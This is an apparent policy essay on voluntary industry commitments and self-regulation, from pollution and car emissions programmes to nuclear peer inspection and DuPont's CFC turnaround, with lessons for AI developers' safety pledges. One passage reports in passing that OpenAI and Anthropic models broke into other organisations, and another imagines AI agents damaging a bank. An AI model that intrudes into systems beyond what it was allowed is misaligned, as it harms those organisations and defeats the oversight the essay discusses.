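Officials brokered promises from polluters, carmakers and food companies long before they brokered any from AI developers. In a typical programme, a government department sets a goal, invites firms to sign up and publishes the names of those that do, but can't punish a firm that stays out or misses the goal. By 2008 the United States had more than 200 such programmes on the environment alone, according to *Study* (2008), an article in the trade magazine Environmental Protection. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, notes that voluntary agreements tend to be popular with the firms they affect and can go ahead where other measures face strong political opposition. Other measures on AI face that kind of opposition in Washington in 2026.

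### What 33/50 achieved

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began its 33/50 programme in 1991. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels, by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* traces the programme's name to these targets. About 1,300 companies joined, though most of those invited did not. Total releases had halved by 1994, a year ahead of schedule, and the EPA called the programme a success.

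The total could not show that, because it included pollution from companies that never joined and counted every cut since 1988, although companies could not join until 1991. The law was also already phasing out two of the 17 chemicals because they destroyed the ozone layer.

Selection effects can also distort comparisons between members and non-members. Imagine 100 factories that pollute equally. Forty have already ordered equipment that will halve their pollution, and the other 60 will reduce theirs by 10%. A voluntary programme opens, and the 40 join because membership requires nothing beyond what they already planned. Five years later, members have cut pollution by 50% and non-members by 10%, even though the programme had no effect.

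The error can also make a programme look less effective than it is. Suppose the 40 members are the dirtiest factories, which would have cut nothing without the programme but cut by 10% with it. Members and non-members have then both cut by 10%, so the programme looks useless even though it caused all of its members' cuts.

Some of 33/50's members probably had more pollution to cut than most firms. According to Resources, an advertisement had named some of the country's worst polluters, and the firms featured prominently in it promptly promised the EPA they would improve. Larger firms were also more likely to join.

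Economists try to correct for this by first estimating how likely each firm was to join, based on observable traits such as its size. They then check whether the firms that were likely to join went on to pollute less, allowing for other differences between firms. For the method to work well, some factor must affect whether a firm joins without otherwise affecting its pollution. Such a factor is hard to find, which is one reason careful researchers have reached different answers about 33/50.

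Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the American chemical industry and found that, after correcting for which firms chose to join, membership reduced toxic releases between 1991 and 1993. It also lowered firms' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profitability. If that is right, members gave up some short-term income for probably larger gains later.

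Shanti Gamper-Rabindran, in a 2006 study, left out the two ozone-destroying chemicals and weighted the others by how toxic they were. She found that the programme had not reduced emissions in several major industries, including chemicals. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, looked at firms in 19 industry groups that the EPA had invited in 1991. They concluded that emissions fell between 1991 and 1995 because of an independent trend, not because of the programme. (This is Neha Khanna; Madhu Khanna wrote the chemical-industry study.)

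Madhu Khanna returned to the subject with Xiang Bi in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012). Using data on individual plants, they found that participants cut releases significantly faster than the rest. The effect was weaker when they counted participation by company, which makes sense if companies that joined didn't involve all their plants, because including the non-participating plants would weaken the measured effect.

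Innes and Sam also found that the programme reduced pollution, but firms seem to have joined partly because they expected more lenient enforcement. The EPA had ruled this out, yet in practice inspectors did go easier on members. An official who reads only the programme's rules could therefore underestimate what the government gave up to get the reductions.

Economists still disagreed about whether 33/50 had worked twenty-one years after it began, although they had unusually good data. American factories must report their toxic releases whether or not they join a voluntary programme. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) used these compulsory reports because Kim and Lyon had shown that firms' voluntary reports of greenhouse gas cuts were biased and might be mere greenwash. AI developers file no equivalent reports, so researchers will find it even harder to work out what the White House Accord achieved.

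### Early and late joiners

American electricity companies joined the Climate Challenge programme for openly political reasons. In 1993 President Clinton promised to return greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, and his administration considered making companies trade pollution permits. The utilities' trade association helped create the programme to show that a law was unnecessary. The Department of Energy said publicly that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation". Each utility wrote its own commitment, reported its own progress and could leave at any time without penalty.

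In October 1996 the department announced that members had committed to cuts equal to 44 million tonnes of carbon by 2000, almost half of what the United States had pledged at a world summit in 1992. But an early evaluation by Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider, covering 50 utilities from 1995 to 1997, found that members had not cut emissions significantly more than non-members.

*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) followed 132 large utilities until the programme ended in 2000. Sixty-two had signed at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 stayed out. After a two-step correction for which utilities chose to join, members as a whole did no better than non-members. Early joiners did significantly better than non-members but late joiners did not, so the late joiners' membership was mostly symbolic.

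Delmas and Montes-Sancho estimate the reduction at 14.1% for early joiners and 1.6% for all members together. These figures seem to be yearly averages. In their example, a utility that joins early emits 0.69 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in 1996 and 0.204 tons in 2000, a fall of 70%, or 14.1% for each of five years. That is hard to believe, because hardly any electricity company can replace its power stations that quickly. Delmas and Montes-Sancho also modelled each utility's emissions per unit of electricity, rather than the change since before the programme, so some early joiners may have been cleaner from the start.

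The differences between the groups are more convincing. Early joiners tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws. They were more often among the biggest sellers in their state and had already spent more on pollution controls. Late joiners had spent less on controls than the utilities that never joined. Some probably joined because staying out had become embarrassing. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the worst polluters, partly because it hadn't signed.

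Early joiners had reason to tolerate members that did nothing, since a programme looks like a better substitute for a law if most of the industry belongs to it. The promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023 produced a similar split between early and late signatories. A government that keeps adding signatories may mostly be adding companies that sign but do little.

### Studies taken together

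Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine studies, done between 1999 and 2007, of voluntary environmental programmes. On average, members improved no more than non-members, and by one estimate non-members improved nearly 8% more. Members did particularly badly in programmes where they checked their own performance. Darnall told *Environmental Protection* that some companies took credit for joining without following the goals. She also blamed weak goals, because a member can meet an easy target and still do less than a non-member that set itself a harder one.

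Nine studies of different programmes are weak evidence for a general conclusion. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (2024) pools 103 studies of 23 programmes and describes the research as inconclusive, partly because most researchers studied one programme at a time and so couldn't test whether stricter programmes do better. A 2007 review of case studies in *Resources* acknowledged that voluntary efforts can play an important role but found no truly convincing evidence of dramatic improvement. The reviewers therefore found it hard to recommend such efforts where a government wants a major change in behaviour.

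Comparing members with non-members can also hide a real effect. If a regulator threatens the whole industry with a rule, companies outside the programme have the same reason to clean up as those inside it. Both groups may then improve equally, and the comparison will show no effect. This matters for programmes like the one examined in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs* (2014), which the EPA set up for the metal-finishing industry with a credible threat of regulation behind it. Such a comparison can only show whether joining had an effect beyond that of the threat.

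### European cars and English food

In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter less than in 1995. Japanese and Korean carmakers made similar promises for 2009. The Commission and the industry published joint progress reports. The AI companies' promises of 2023 mostly lacked such numerical targets, deadlines and regular checks.

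New cars still averaged about 154 grams in 2008. The carmakers had made roughly two-thirds of the promised cut, and some of that would have happened anyway as buyers switched to diesel to save on fuel. Engines became more efficient, but manufacturers used much of the gain to sell heavier and more powerful cars, which earned them more. Because the target was an average for the whole association, a single company could miss it by a wide margin without breaking any promise of its own.

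Switzerland's car importers made a similar promise in 2002 and missed by a similar margin. They agreed to cut average fuel consumption from 8.4 litres per 100 kilometres in 2000 to 6.4 litres in 2008, but reached only 7.14 litres, 63% of the promised cut, according to Quandt (2010), in *Voluntary approaches in climate policy*. After interviewing Swiss importers and car experts, Quandt attributed the poor results of both agreements largely to strategic behaviour and to a threat of regulation that wasn't credible.

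The European Union replaced the carmakers' promise with a law in 2009. The law set an overall average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre for new cars, phased in by 2015, and gave each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars. The fine rose to 95 euros per car for each gram over the target after the first three. A company that sold a million cars at 10 grams over its target would have owed about 710 million euros. The industry reached the 130-gram average two years early.

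The law made manufacturers meet its target, but the target applied to laboratory tests, so the real reduction was smaller than it looked. Manufacturers became better at the tests, and by 2015 new cars were using about 40% more fuel on the road than their official figures, compared with less than 10% more in 2001. An AI law that required developers to pass a fixed set of safety tests could have the same problem.

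England's Public Health Responsibility Deal, which the Department of Health launched in 2011, required less of companies. More than 700 organisations eventually signed it. Food and drink companies chose from a list of pledges, such as printing calories on menus or reducing salt, and reported on their own progress each year. Most pledges had no firm numerical target. Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association, refused to sign the alcohol pledges because they thought them too weak.

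Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine evaluated the deal and found that companies had often reported things they were already doing or had planned before they signed. The government announced that drinks companies had exceeded their pledge to take a billion units of alcohol off the market, but researchers in Sheffield objected that the official method couldn't separate the companies' efforts from ordinary changes in what people drank. The industry also made a more precise pledge to put health information on 80% of bottles and cans by the end of 2013, and came within about a percentage point of that target.

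Salt is the most useful comparison because the arrangement before the Responsibility Deal was also voluntary. From 2003 the Food Standards Agency, a regulator, had set salt targets for dozens of foods, tracked progress and pressed companies that lagged. Laverty and colleagues (2019) found that men's average daily salt intake fell by 0.20 grams a year under that arrangement and by 0.11 grams a year after the Responsibility Deal replaced it. They estimated that the slowdown led to about 9,900 extra cases of heart disease and stroke by 2017. That estimate relies on a few surveys, and the easiest cuts may have come first, so salt intake might have fallen more slowly under any scheme. Still, the result does not support the idea that companies do more when a regulator steps back.

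The Responsibility Deal cost most companies very little. The European carmakers' promise could have cost them a great deal, and they kept only the part that still let them sell the cars they wanted.

### Automatic brakes and a toxic chemical

In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the American market promised to fit nearly all their new light vehicles with automatic emergency braking, which brakes by itself when the car is about to hit something. Each company had to reach 95% in the production year that began in September 2022, with three more years for heavier vehicles. The federal road-safety regulator brokered the promise with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. An annual public report showed what share of each company's vehicles had the system. All 20 companies met the 2022 target.

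These brakes prevent about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, so the benefit to the public is large. It is less certain how much of that benefit came from the promise, because some luxury brands already fitted the brakes as standard, the technology was becoming cheaper, and the insurers' institute gave its top safety ratings only to models that offered them. Carmakers could no longer sell the brakes as an optional extra, but they could add the cost to the price of the car, and none had to worry that a large rival would save money by leaving them out. The regulator claimed that the promise would bring the brakes to every car three years sooner than a rule would.

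Consumer groups had petitioned for a rule two months before the promise, but the regulator turned them down in January 2017, partly because the carmakers were already acting. The promise also set a low bar, since a system could qualify by slowing a car by 10 miles an hour in a test at 25 miles an hour.

Congress later ordered the regulator to write a rule, which it finished in 2024. The rule requires new cars, by September 2029, to be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour and to detect pedestrians in the dark. The regulator estimated the extra cost at about $23 per vehicle. Although carmakers had kept their promise to fit the brakes, their main trade association sued in January 2025 to overturn the rule on how well the brakes must work. It argued that available technology couldn't meet the standard, and it may be right.

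The other successful programme targeted PFOA, a chemical used to make non-stick and stain-resistant coatings. It stays in the body for years and is linked to cancer. In 2006 the EPA invited eight companies, including DuPont and 3M, to cut their emissions of PFOA and related chemicals, and the amounts left in their products, by 95% from 2000 levels by 2010. It also asked them to work towards eliminating the chemicals by 2015. Each company reported every year, the EPA published the results, and all eight met the goals.

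The companies had strong private reasons to sign. DuPont had just agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle claims that it had hidden what it knew about PFOA, and it faced lawsuits from people who lived near its plant in West Virginia. The amount of PFOA in Americans' blood fell by more than 70% between 2000 and 2018, but 3M must account for part of that because it had begun to leave the business in 2000. The companies published no total for what the change cost them, but they could keep selling most of their products because they had found substitute chemicals.

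One replacement was GenX, which DuPont adopted and its spin-off Chemours then made in North Carolina. In 2017 residents of the Wilmington area learned that GenX had been entering the river that supplied their drinking water. The EPA later concluded that very small doses harm the livers of laboratory animals. The stewardship programme had named the old chemicals but let companies choose replacements that nobody had yet shown to be safe. Meanwhile, Chinese manufacturers that had made no commitments to the EPA expanded their production of PFOA.

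A company can keep a narrow promise while the danger shifts to activities the promise doesn't cover. For example, an AI developer that promised to have every model checked before public release could keep its most capable model for internal use without having to let anyone outside the company check it.

### When firms follow through

Industry-wide cases can't show which members were sincere. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied individual American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They looked at whether compliance improved at the sites that had formally committed to finding and reporting their own violations.

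Sites were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. A company that makes a promise while officials are preparing a case against it mainly wants the case to go away, and once that happens it has little reason to keep the promise. Regular inspections also put pressure on a company, but they continue after it signs and reassure it that its competitors aren't cheating.

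Selection could also explain the finding. Managers who volunteer before anyone threatens them may already care more about obeying the law, so they would follow through under any system. Either way, the finding is a reason not to rely on promises made during a scandal. OpenAI and Anthropic both pledged to admit outside evaluators within about two months of disclosing that their models had broken into other organisations.

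Sites with a history of breaking the rules were significantly less likely to keep their commitments, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-policing can't replace traditional enforcement. Among the AI companies, xAI has one of the weakest records on safety reports, so its signature on the Accord deserves less trust than the others' until outsiders can check what it does.

### What the kept promises had in common

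| Promise | What each firm owed | Who checked | Cost of keeping it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European cars, 1998 | Nothing individually; one average for the association | The Commission and the industry | High: fewer heavy, profitable cars | About two-thirds of the promised cut |
| Responsibility Deal, 2011 | Pledges it had picked itself | Mostly the firm | Usually low | Much of it already under way |
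| Automatic braking, 2016 | Brakes on 95% of its light vehicles | The regulator and an insurers' institute | Modest, and buyers could pay it | All 20 met the 2022 target |
| PFOA, 2006 | A 95% cut, then elimination | The EPA, from firms' own reports | Unknown, but substitutes existed | All eight met it |

In both successful programmes, each company had its own numerical target and could see the others' progress, which was public. A few companies made up most of each market, which limited free riding at home. They already knew how to do what they had promised. The European carmakers also had a precise target and a deadline, so a target and a deadline aren't enough by themselves.

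The cost to companies may explain the results better than the design of the programmes does. Companies could add automatic brakes or adopt new coatings and keep selling the same kinds of products, while the European promise required them to sell different cars. Four cases aren't enough to separate the effects of cost and design, because the cheaper promises were also easier to check, as was true of the AI companies' promises.

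The AI industry has some of the same advantages. A handful of companies build the most capable models, so a regulator could publish results for all of them on a single page. The six signatories of the White House Accord each owe an outside audit, which auditors already know how to do in other fields, and the cost is small next to their revenue. The precedents suggest that most signatories will complete the audit if somebody publishes which of them have done so. They give much less reason to expect a company to hold back a profitable model because of a voluntary promise, since neither of the successful programmes involved a commitment like that.

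Binding rules followed both successes. In 2020 the EPA required companies to get its review before resuming many of the abandoned uses of PFOA's chemical family. By then the eight companies had little to lose from the rule, which mainly kept others from taking up the uses they had abandoned. The braking rule required much more of carmakers than they had promised, and it was challenged in court.

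## When has an industry policed itself effectively?

Officials proposed the promises on automatic brakes and PFOA, but some industries have begun policing themselves on their own initiative, usually after a disaster alarmed companies across the industry. American nuclear operators did this after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and chemical companies did it after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984. The nuclear operators gave their inspectors much more power than the chemical companies did.

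### How nuclear operators watch each other

Within weeks of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, electricity executives decided they needed a way "to help each other focus on safety". They later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that they had confused being safe with obeying the regulations. A panel set up by President Carter also recommended an industry body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The result was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it ever since.

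INPO sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other companies to inspect each plant. Operators help write the standards, but INPO has the final say, according to slides on the website of CSIS, a Washington think tank. The inspectors look for excellence, a higher standard than the law requires. At a yearly conference, the chief executives see a ranking of the plants from best to worst in a closed session, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

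The executives care about each other's rankings because one company's accident could turn the public against all of them, and because the Price-Anderson Act makes operators share the cost of a large accident at any plant. If 27 companies split a $10 billion bill equally, for example, each would pay about $370 million, even if another company caused the accident. But the act charges essentially flat rates, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out, so a careful operator pays as much as a careless one. The act therefore gives operators more reason to monitor each other than to improve their own plants.

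Ordinary insurance helps to fill that gap. INPO's inspections influence the premiums that operators pay to NEIL, an insurer owned by its customers, so a bad inspection can cost a company money as well as embarrass its chief executive. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in December 1984, and described the problems as longstanding. A year later they found that performance had worsened, according to TMIA, a group that campaigns on nuclear safety. The plant kept running until 31 March 1987, when the NRC ordered its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to shut down both working reactors because of misconduct by the operators, some of whom had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president,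 Zack Pate, called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and the company's top executives left the following year.

INPO's inspections identified the decline more than two years before the shutdown, but peer pressure failed because Philadelphia Electric tolerated its colleagues' disapproval until the NRC closed its plant. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard history of INPO, describes a dramatic improvement in nuclear safety, and elsewhere he called the NRC the industry's "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By 2000 INPO had shown the NRC its assessment of a plant only twice, and one of those disclosures led to a shutdown. Operators who know this can happen have a reason to act on INPO's first warning.

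Not everyone thought the NRC was a tough regulator. The Project On Government Oversight complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that since 1984 the NRC had dismissed more than half of 62 high-priority safety issues without requiring operators to do anything. If the NRC was that weak, either INPO deserves more of the credit for safer plants or the plants improved less than Rees thought.

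It is hard to tell which, because the NRC also changed its own rules after the accident, and every operator joined INPO. Rees based his book on well over a hundred interviews, but he had no non-members to compare with members. In 1985 an NRC commissioner said the agency put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50%. None happened in the United States, but at those odds that could have been luck.

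### Responsible Care

Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and people mostly didn't distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership.

Under the codes, companies had to have a programme for reducing waste, for example, but didn't have to cut waste by any set amount. A company could meet the waste requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had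 never done so.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program reduced pollution. They studied 3,606 American plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Using the toxic releases that plants must report by law, and giving more weight to more poisonous chemicals, they compared each plant's releases with the amount expected for its size and type of product. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the program, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

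That second finding is less certain than the first. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But this test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by almost half. The improvement sped up after Responsible Care began, but only among companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies that hadn't joined.

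Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the selection effect, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, if political pressure over a factory in New Jersey led Dow Chemical to join, its Louisiana factory would become a member too, although nothing had changed in Louisiana. They compared plants like the Louisiana one with similar plants outside the programme and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline.

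The size of that effect is uncertain. The method assumes that what Dow learns at its plants in New Jersey doesn't help it clean up those in Louisiana. A working version of the study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, which used fewer plants and a different measure of pollution, found no change in pollution on average and increases of 7% to 9% in only some tests. Neither version found that Responsible Care reduced pollution.

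In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two researchers estimate that membership did reduce accidents, by about three a year for every 100 plants, or 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, but even that would avoid losses of $180 million a year.

An explosion wrecks a company's own equipment and stops production, while most of the harm from a legal release of toxic gas falls on the neighbours. That could explain why the programme reduced accidents but not pollution. Companies will voluntarily follow good advice from their competitors if it saves them money, but they need more than advice to reduce harm to others.

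### Adding outside auditors

The association began to replace its codes with a new management system in 2002 and announced a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed a certificate from an independent auditor. This seemed to fix the most obvious fault in Responsible Care. It also let researchers compare members, both before and after the change, with plants that had never belonged.

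Third-party certification made no detectable difference in two studies. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a small improvement.

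Auditors decide whether a company's management system conforms to the association's specification, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Management System Technical Specification*. This may explain the result, because a company can have an excellent system for setting targets and still set easy ones. King, writing for the Tuck School of Business in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, lists what effective programmes have in common and puts outside coercion, from campaigners or the threat of a law, ahead of impartial checks. Certification gave Responsible Care impartial checks but no outside coercion. The White House Accord's audits of AI companies could fail for the same reason, since the companies write their own standards and face no penalty for a bad report.

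### Could AI developers copy INPO?

The AI industry's nearest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI. The Forum runs a fund for independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement for members to share information. Neither involves inspecting or ranking members. Few details of how members share information are public, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, by the lawyer Nicholas Felstead.

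| | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies before 2002 | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Every US operator | About 180 companies with most of the output | Most leading US developers, but not xAI |
| Competition between members | Weak | Strong | Very strong |
| Who inspects | INPO staff and engineers from other plants | The company itself | Outside evaluators, on terms the company accepts |
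| Cost of a bad result | Low ranking, higher premiums | An offer of help | No fixed cost |
| Regulator in reserve | NRC can close a plant | Environmental agencies, but not to enforce the codes | No general power to suspend an unsafe model |

AI developers are few enough to watch each other closely, and a disaster at one could bring strict laws for them all. But unlike nuclear operators, they don't share the cost of each other's accidents. If OpenAI's agents damage a bank, Anthropic owes nothing and may even gain the bank as a customer. An accident at one developer clearly harms the others only if it is bad enough to turn customers or legislators against the whole industry.

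Rivalry is the larger obstacle. A utility in Pennsylvania could lend its best engineer to inspect a plant in California because the two companies hardly competed for customers. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic's unreleased model would learn things worth billions of dollars. In 2025 each company ran its own safety tests on the other's models, which shows that rivals can check each other. But they tested only models already public. Independent evaluators such as METR are a better choice for unreleased models, although developers limit their access too.

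AI inspectors would also have trouble deciding what to measure. *Changing Business as Usual*, by the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes this problem at BP. BP reported in 2009 that its rates of injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% in ten years. But in 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery had killed 15 people, and investigators found that managers had measured and rewarded preventing everyday injuries rather than explosions. Ranking AI developers by how often their chatbots give harmful answers could be just as misleading about the risk of losing control of a model.

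Morse's *BP Deepwater Horizon* emphasises that the commission wanted the oil industry to create a body like INPO, but only as a supplement to government regulation. The commission concluded that oil companies would not do enough to prevent accidents without effective government oversight. AI developers could set up inspections and a private ranking next year if they wanted to, but they can't create a government regulator like the NRC. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a dangerous model would be the closest equivalent.

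### Does competition law forbid it?

AI companies say competition law makes them nervous about working together. Anthropic asked the government in 2024 to explain what safety cooperation the law allows, and OpenAI has lobbied for protection. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output without asking whether they had any benefits. They judge most other agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against the harm.

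Felstead thinks that most safety cooperation is probably legal. If rivals tested each other's models, shared incident reports or built a model together for safety research, a court would probably weigh the effects and approve. The firms would have to avoid discussing prices and launch dates. But a lawsuit is expensive even for the winner, and private parties can sue as well as the government. In December 2024 the two federal competition agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which had described some kinds of cooperation that the agencies would presume lawful.

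The companies have a much better case when it comes to pausing together. Felstead examines four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when somebody's model turns out to have a dangerous ability:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement, so there is little legal risk.
- If they sign a contract to pause together, a court could treat it as an agreement to limit output and condemn it automatically.
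- If they each promise a shared auditor to stop when it finds a danger at any of them, the risk remains, but they have a better argument for a court to weigh the benefits.
- If a law requires the pause, companies that obey it don't violate competition law.

Amodei therefore had a point when he said in September that a joint slowdown would need the government's help. Felstead suggests amending a 1993 law that protects joint research to also cover pauses that have a time limit, a specific safety reason and outside review. A company can already describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask how the department would respond. A developer that says competition law stops it from cooperating is more convincing if it has asked for such a response.

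Punishment is also difficult because, as King and Lenox note, competition law often limits the penalties a trade association can impose on its members. If the Frontier Model Forum expelled a developer for failing an inspection, that developer could claim that its rivals had conspired to damage it. King and Lenox recommend leaving sanctions to well-informed outsiders. An AI association could pass a bad inspection report to a federal agency, as INPO has done with the NRC, and the agency would decide how to respond.

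## What turns a company from an opponent of a rule into a supporter?

An agency can act on a bad report only if a law gives it the power to. Companies usually fight such laws, but sometimes one changes sides. DuPont, an American chemical company, spent more than a decade resisting limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, then supported a treaty to restrict them.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

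Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, make foam and clean circuit boards. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of US capacity to produce them and nearly a quarter of the world's (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light.

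DuPont asked for two or three years' delay, helped pay for research, and promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed a serious danger. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* reports that DuPont advertised this promise in the New York Times in 1975, and that about two weeks later a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman calling the ozone theory "a load of rubbish".

CFC producers began losing customers before the government acted. Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, gave up CFC sprays in 1975, and other companies followed. The United States banned most such sprays in 1978, but most European countries didn't, and American producers lost about 20% of the world market. They were left with too many factories, and the price of CFCs only kept pace with inflation for more than a decade.

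In 1980 the EPA proposed to limit other uses of CFCs, and DuPont helped found a lobby group to resist it. The Reagan administration was reluctant to issue new rules, and newer studies predicted less damage to the ozone layer. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began a review and found that growing CFC production would thin the ozone layer significantly in almost every scenario they tested. That September DuPont announced support for international limits. A year later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the 1990s, and DuPont backed the treaty. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%. Within a week DuPont said it would stop making CFCs altogether.

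### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont said it based its 1988 decision on the science, and one of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects in the week of the decision. The panel's report does seem to have determined the timing. But DuPont had already changed direction in 1986, when scientists still disagreed about what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. European producers had access to the same research but accepted only limits loose enough to let their output keep growing. They had kept their aerosol business, so they had more to lose.

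Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise DuPont's profit motive. The main CFCs were no longer very profitable, while DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and to face less competition because they were harder to make. Customers would not switch while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for the substitutes. The higher price would hardly matter to the public. If a $600 refrigerator contained $1 worth of CFCs, a substitute at eight times the price would add only $7.

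DuPont seems to have bet on its ability to develop substitutes for CFCs, although some writers claim it already had them ready. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) compared American patents that mentioned 14 possible substitutes with patents on other industrial chemicals. It found that the Montreal Protocol increased patents on the substitutes by about 400%, or 135% by a second method. The number of patents rose gradually, whereas companies that had been hiding a breakthrough would probably have rushed to patent it after the treaty.

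Another theory is that DuPont lost interest in CFCs because its patents were running out. DuPont denied this, and according to *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998), the CFC patents had expired in the 1940s. Smith also rules out a change of management as the explanation.

DuPont wanted a treaty because it feared rules that applied only in the United States. One of the two scientists behind the 1986 review and the director of the lobby group both thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. They had seen what happened when the aerosol ban applied only to American companies. The treaty also required less of DuPont than the EPA wanted. The EPA wanted to end production within ten years, while DuPont wanted 20 to 30.

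There is little sign that DuPont feared lawsuits. Maxwell and Briscoe offer no evidence that it did, and a skin cancer patient could hardly have proved whose CFCs were responsible.

The threat of American rules probably convinced DuPont that it could not carry on as before, and the prospect of selling substitutes made a treaty more attractive than a long fight. DuPont expected to gain, so it did not act against its interests in 1986. It gained less than it had hoped, because in 1990 Congress taxed the extra profits from the remaining CFCs and set an eventual ban on the most widely used substitute. Electronics companies also found ways to clean circuit boards without buying a substitute from DuPont.

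### Raising rivals' costs

A company can profit from a rule that is expensive to obey if the rule costs its competitors more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this strategy raising rivals' costs in 1983. Suppose a safety rule costs Larch, the invented AI developer, $2 a year per customer because it already does most of what the rule requires, and costs its rival Alder $10. If Alder raises its price by $10, Larch can raise its own by $6 without losing customers to Alder, and earn $4 more per customer after paying for the rule. With 100 million customers, it makes an extra $400 million a year, as long as few people stop using AI.

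Many people suspected Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro cigarettes, of this strategy when it supported a 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over tobacco. It was the only major tobacco company to support the law.

 Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire* lists the warnings, advertising limits and product standards that it was willing to accept.

Philip Morris had about 51% of the American market and its nearest competitor, Reynolds American, had about 28%, according to Investor's Business Daily. Advertising limits hurt a company less if smokers already know its brand. Cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 could stay on the market without the FDA's approval, while most later products needed it. Competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", and an analyst quoted by Oneindia (2007) said Reynolds didn't want Camel to be stuck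 at 10% of the market.

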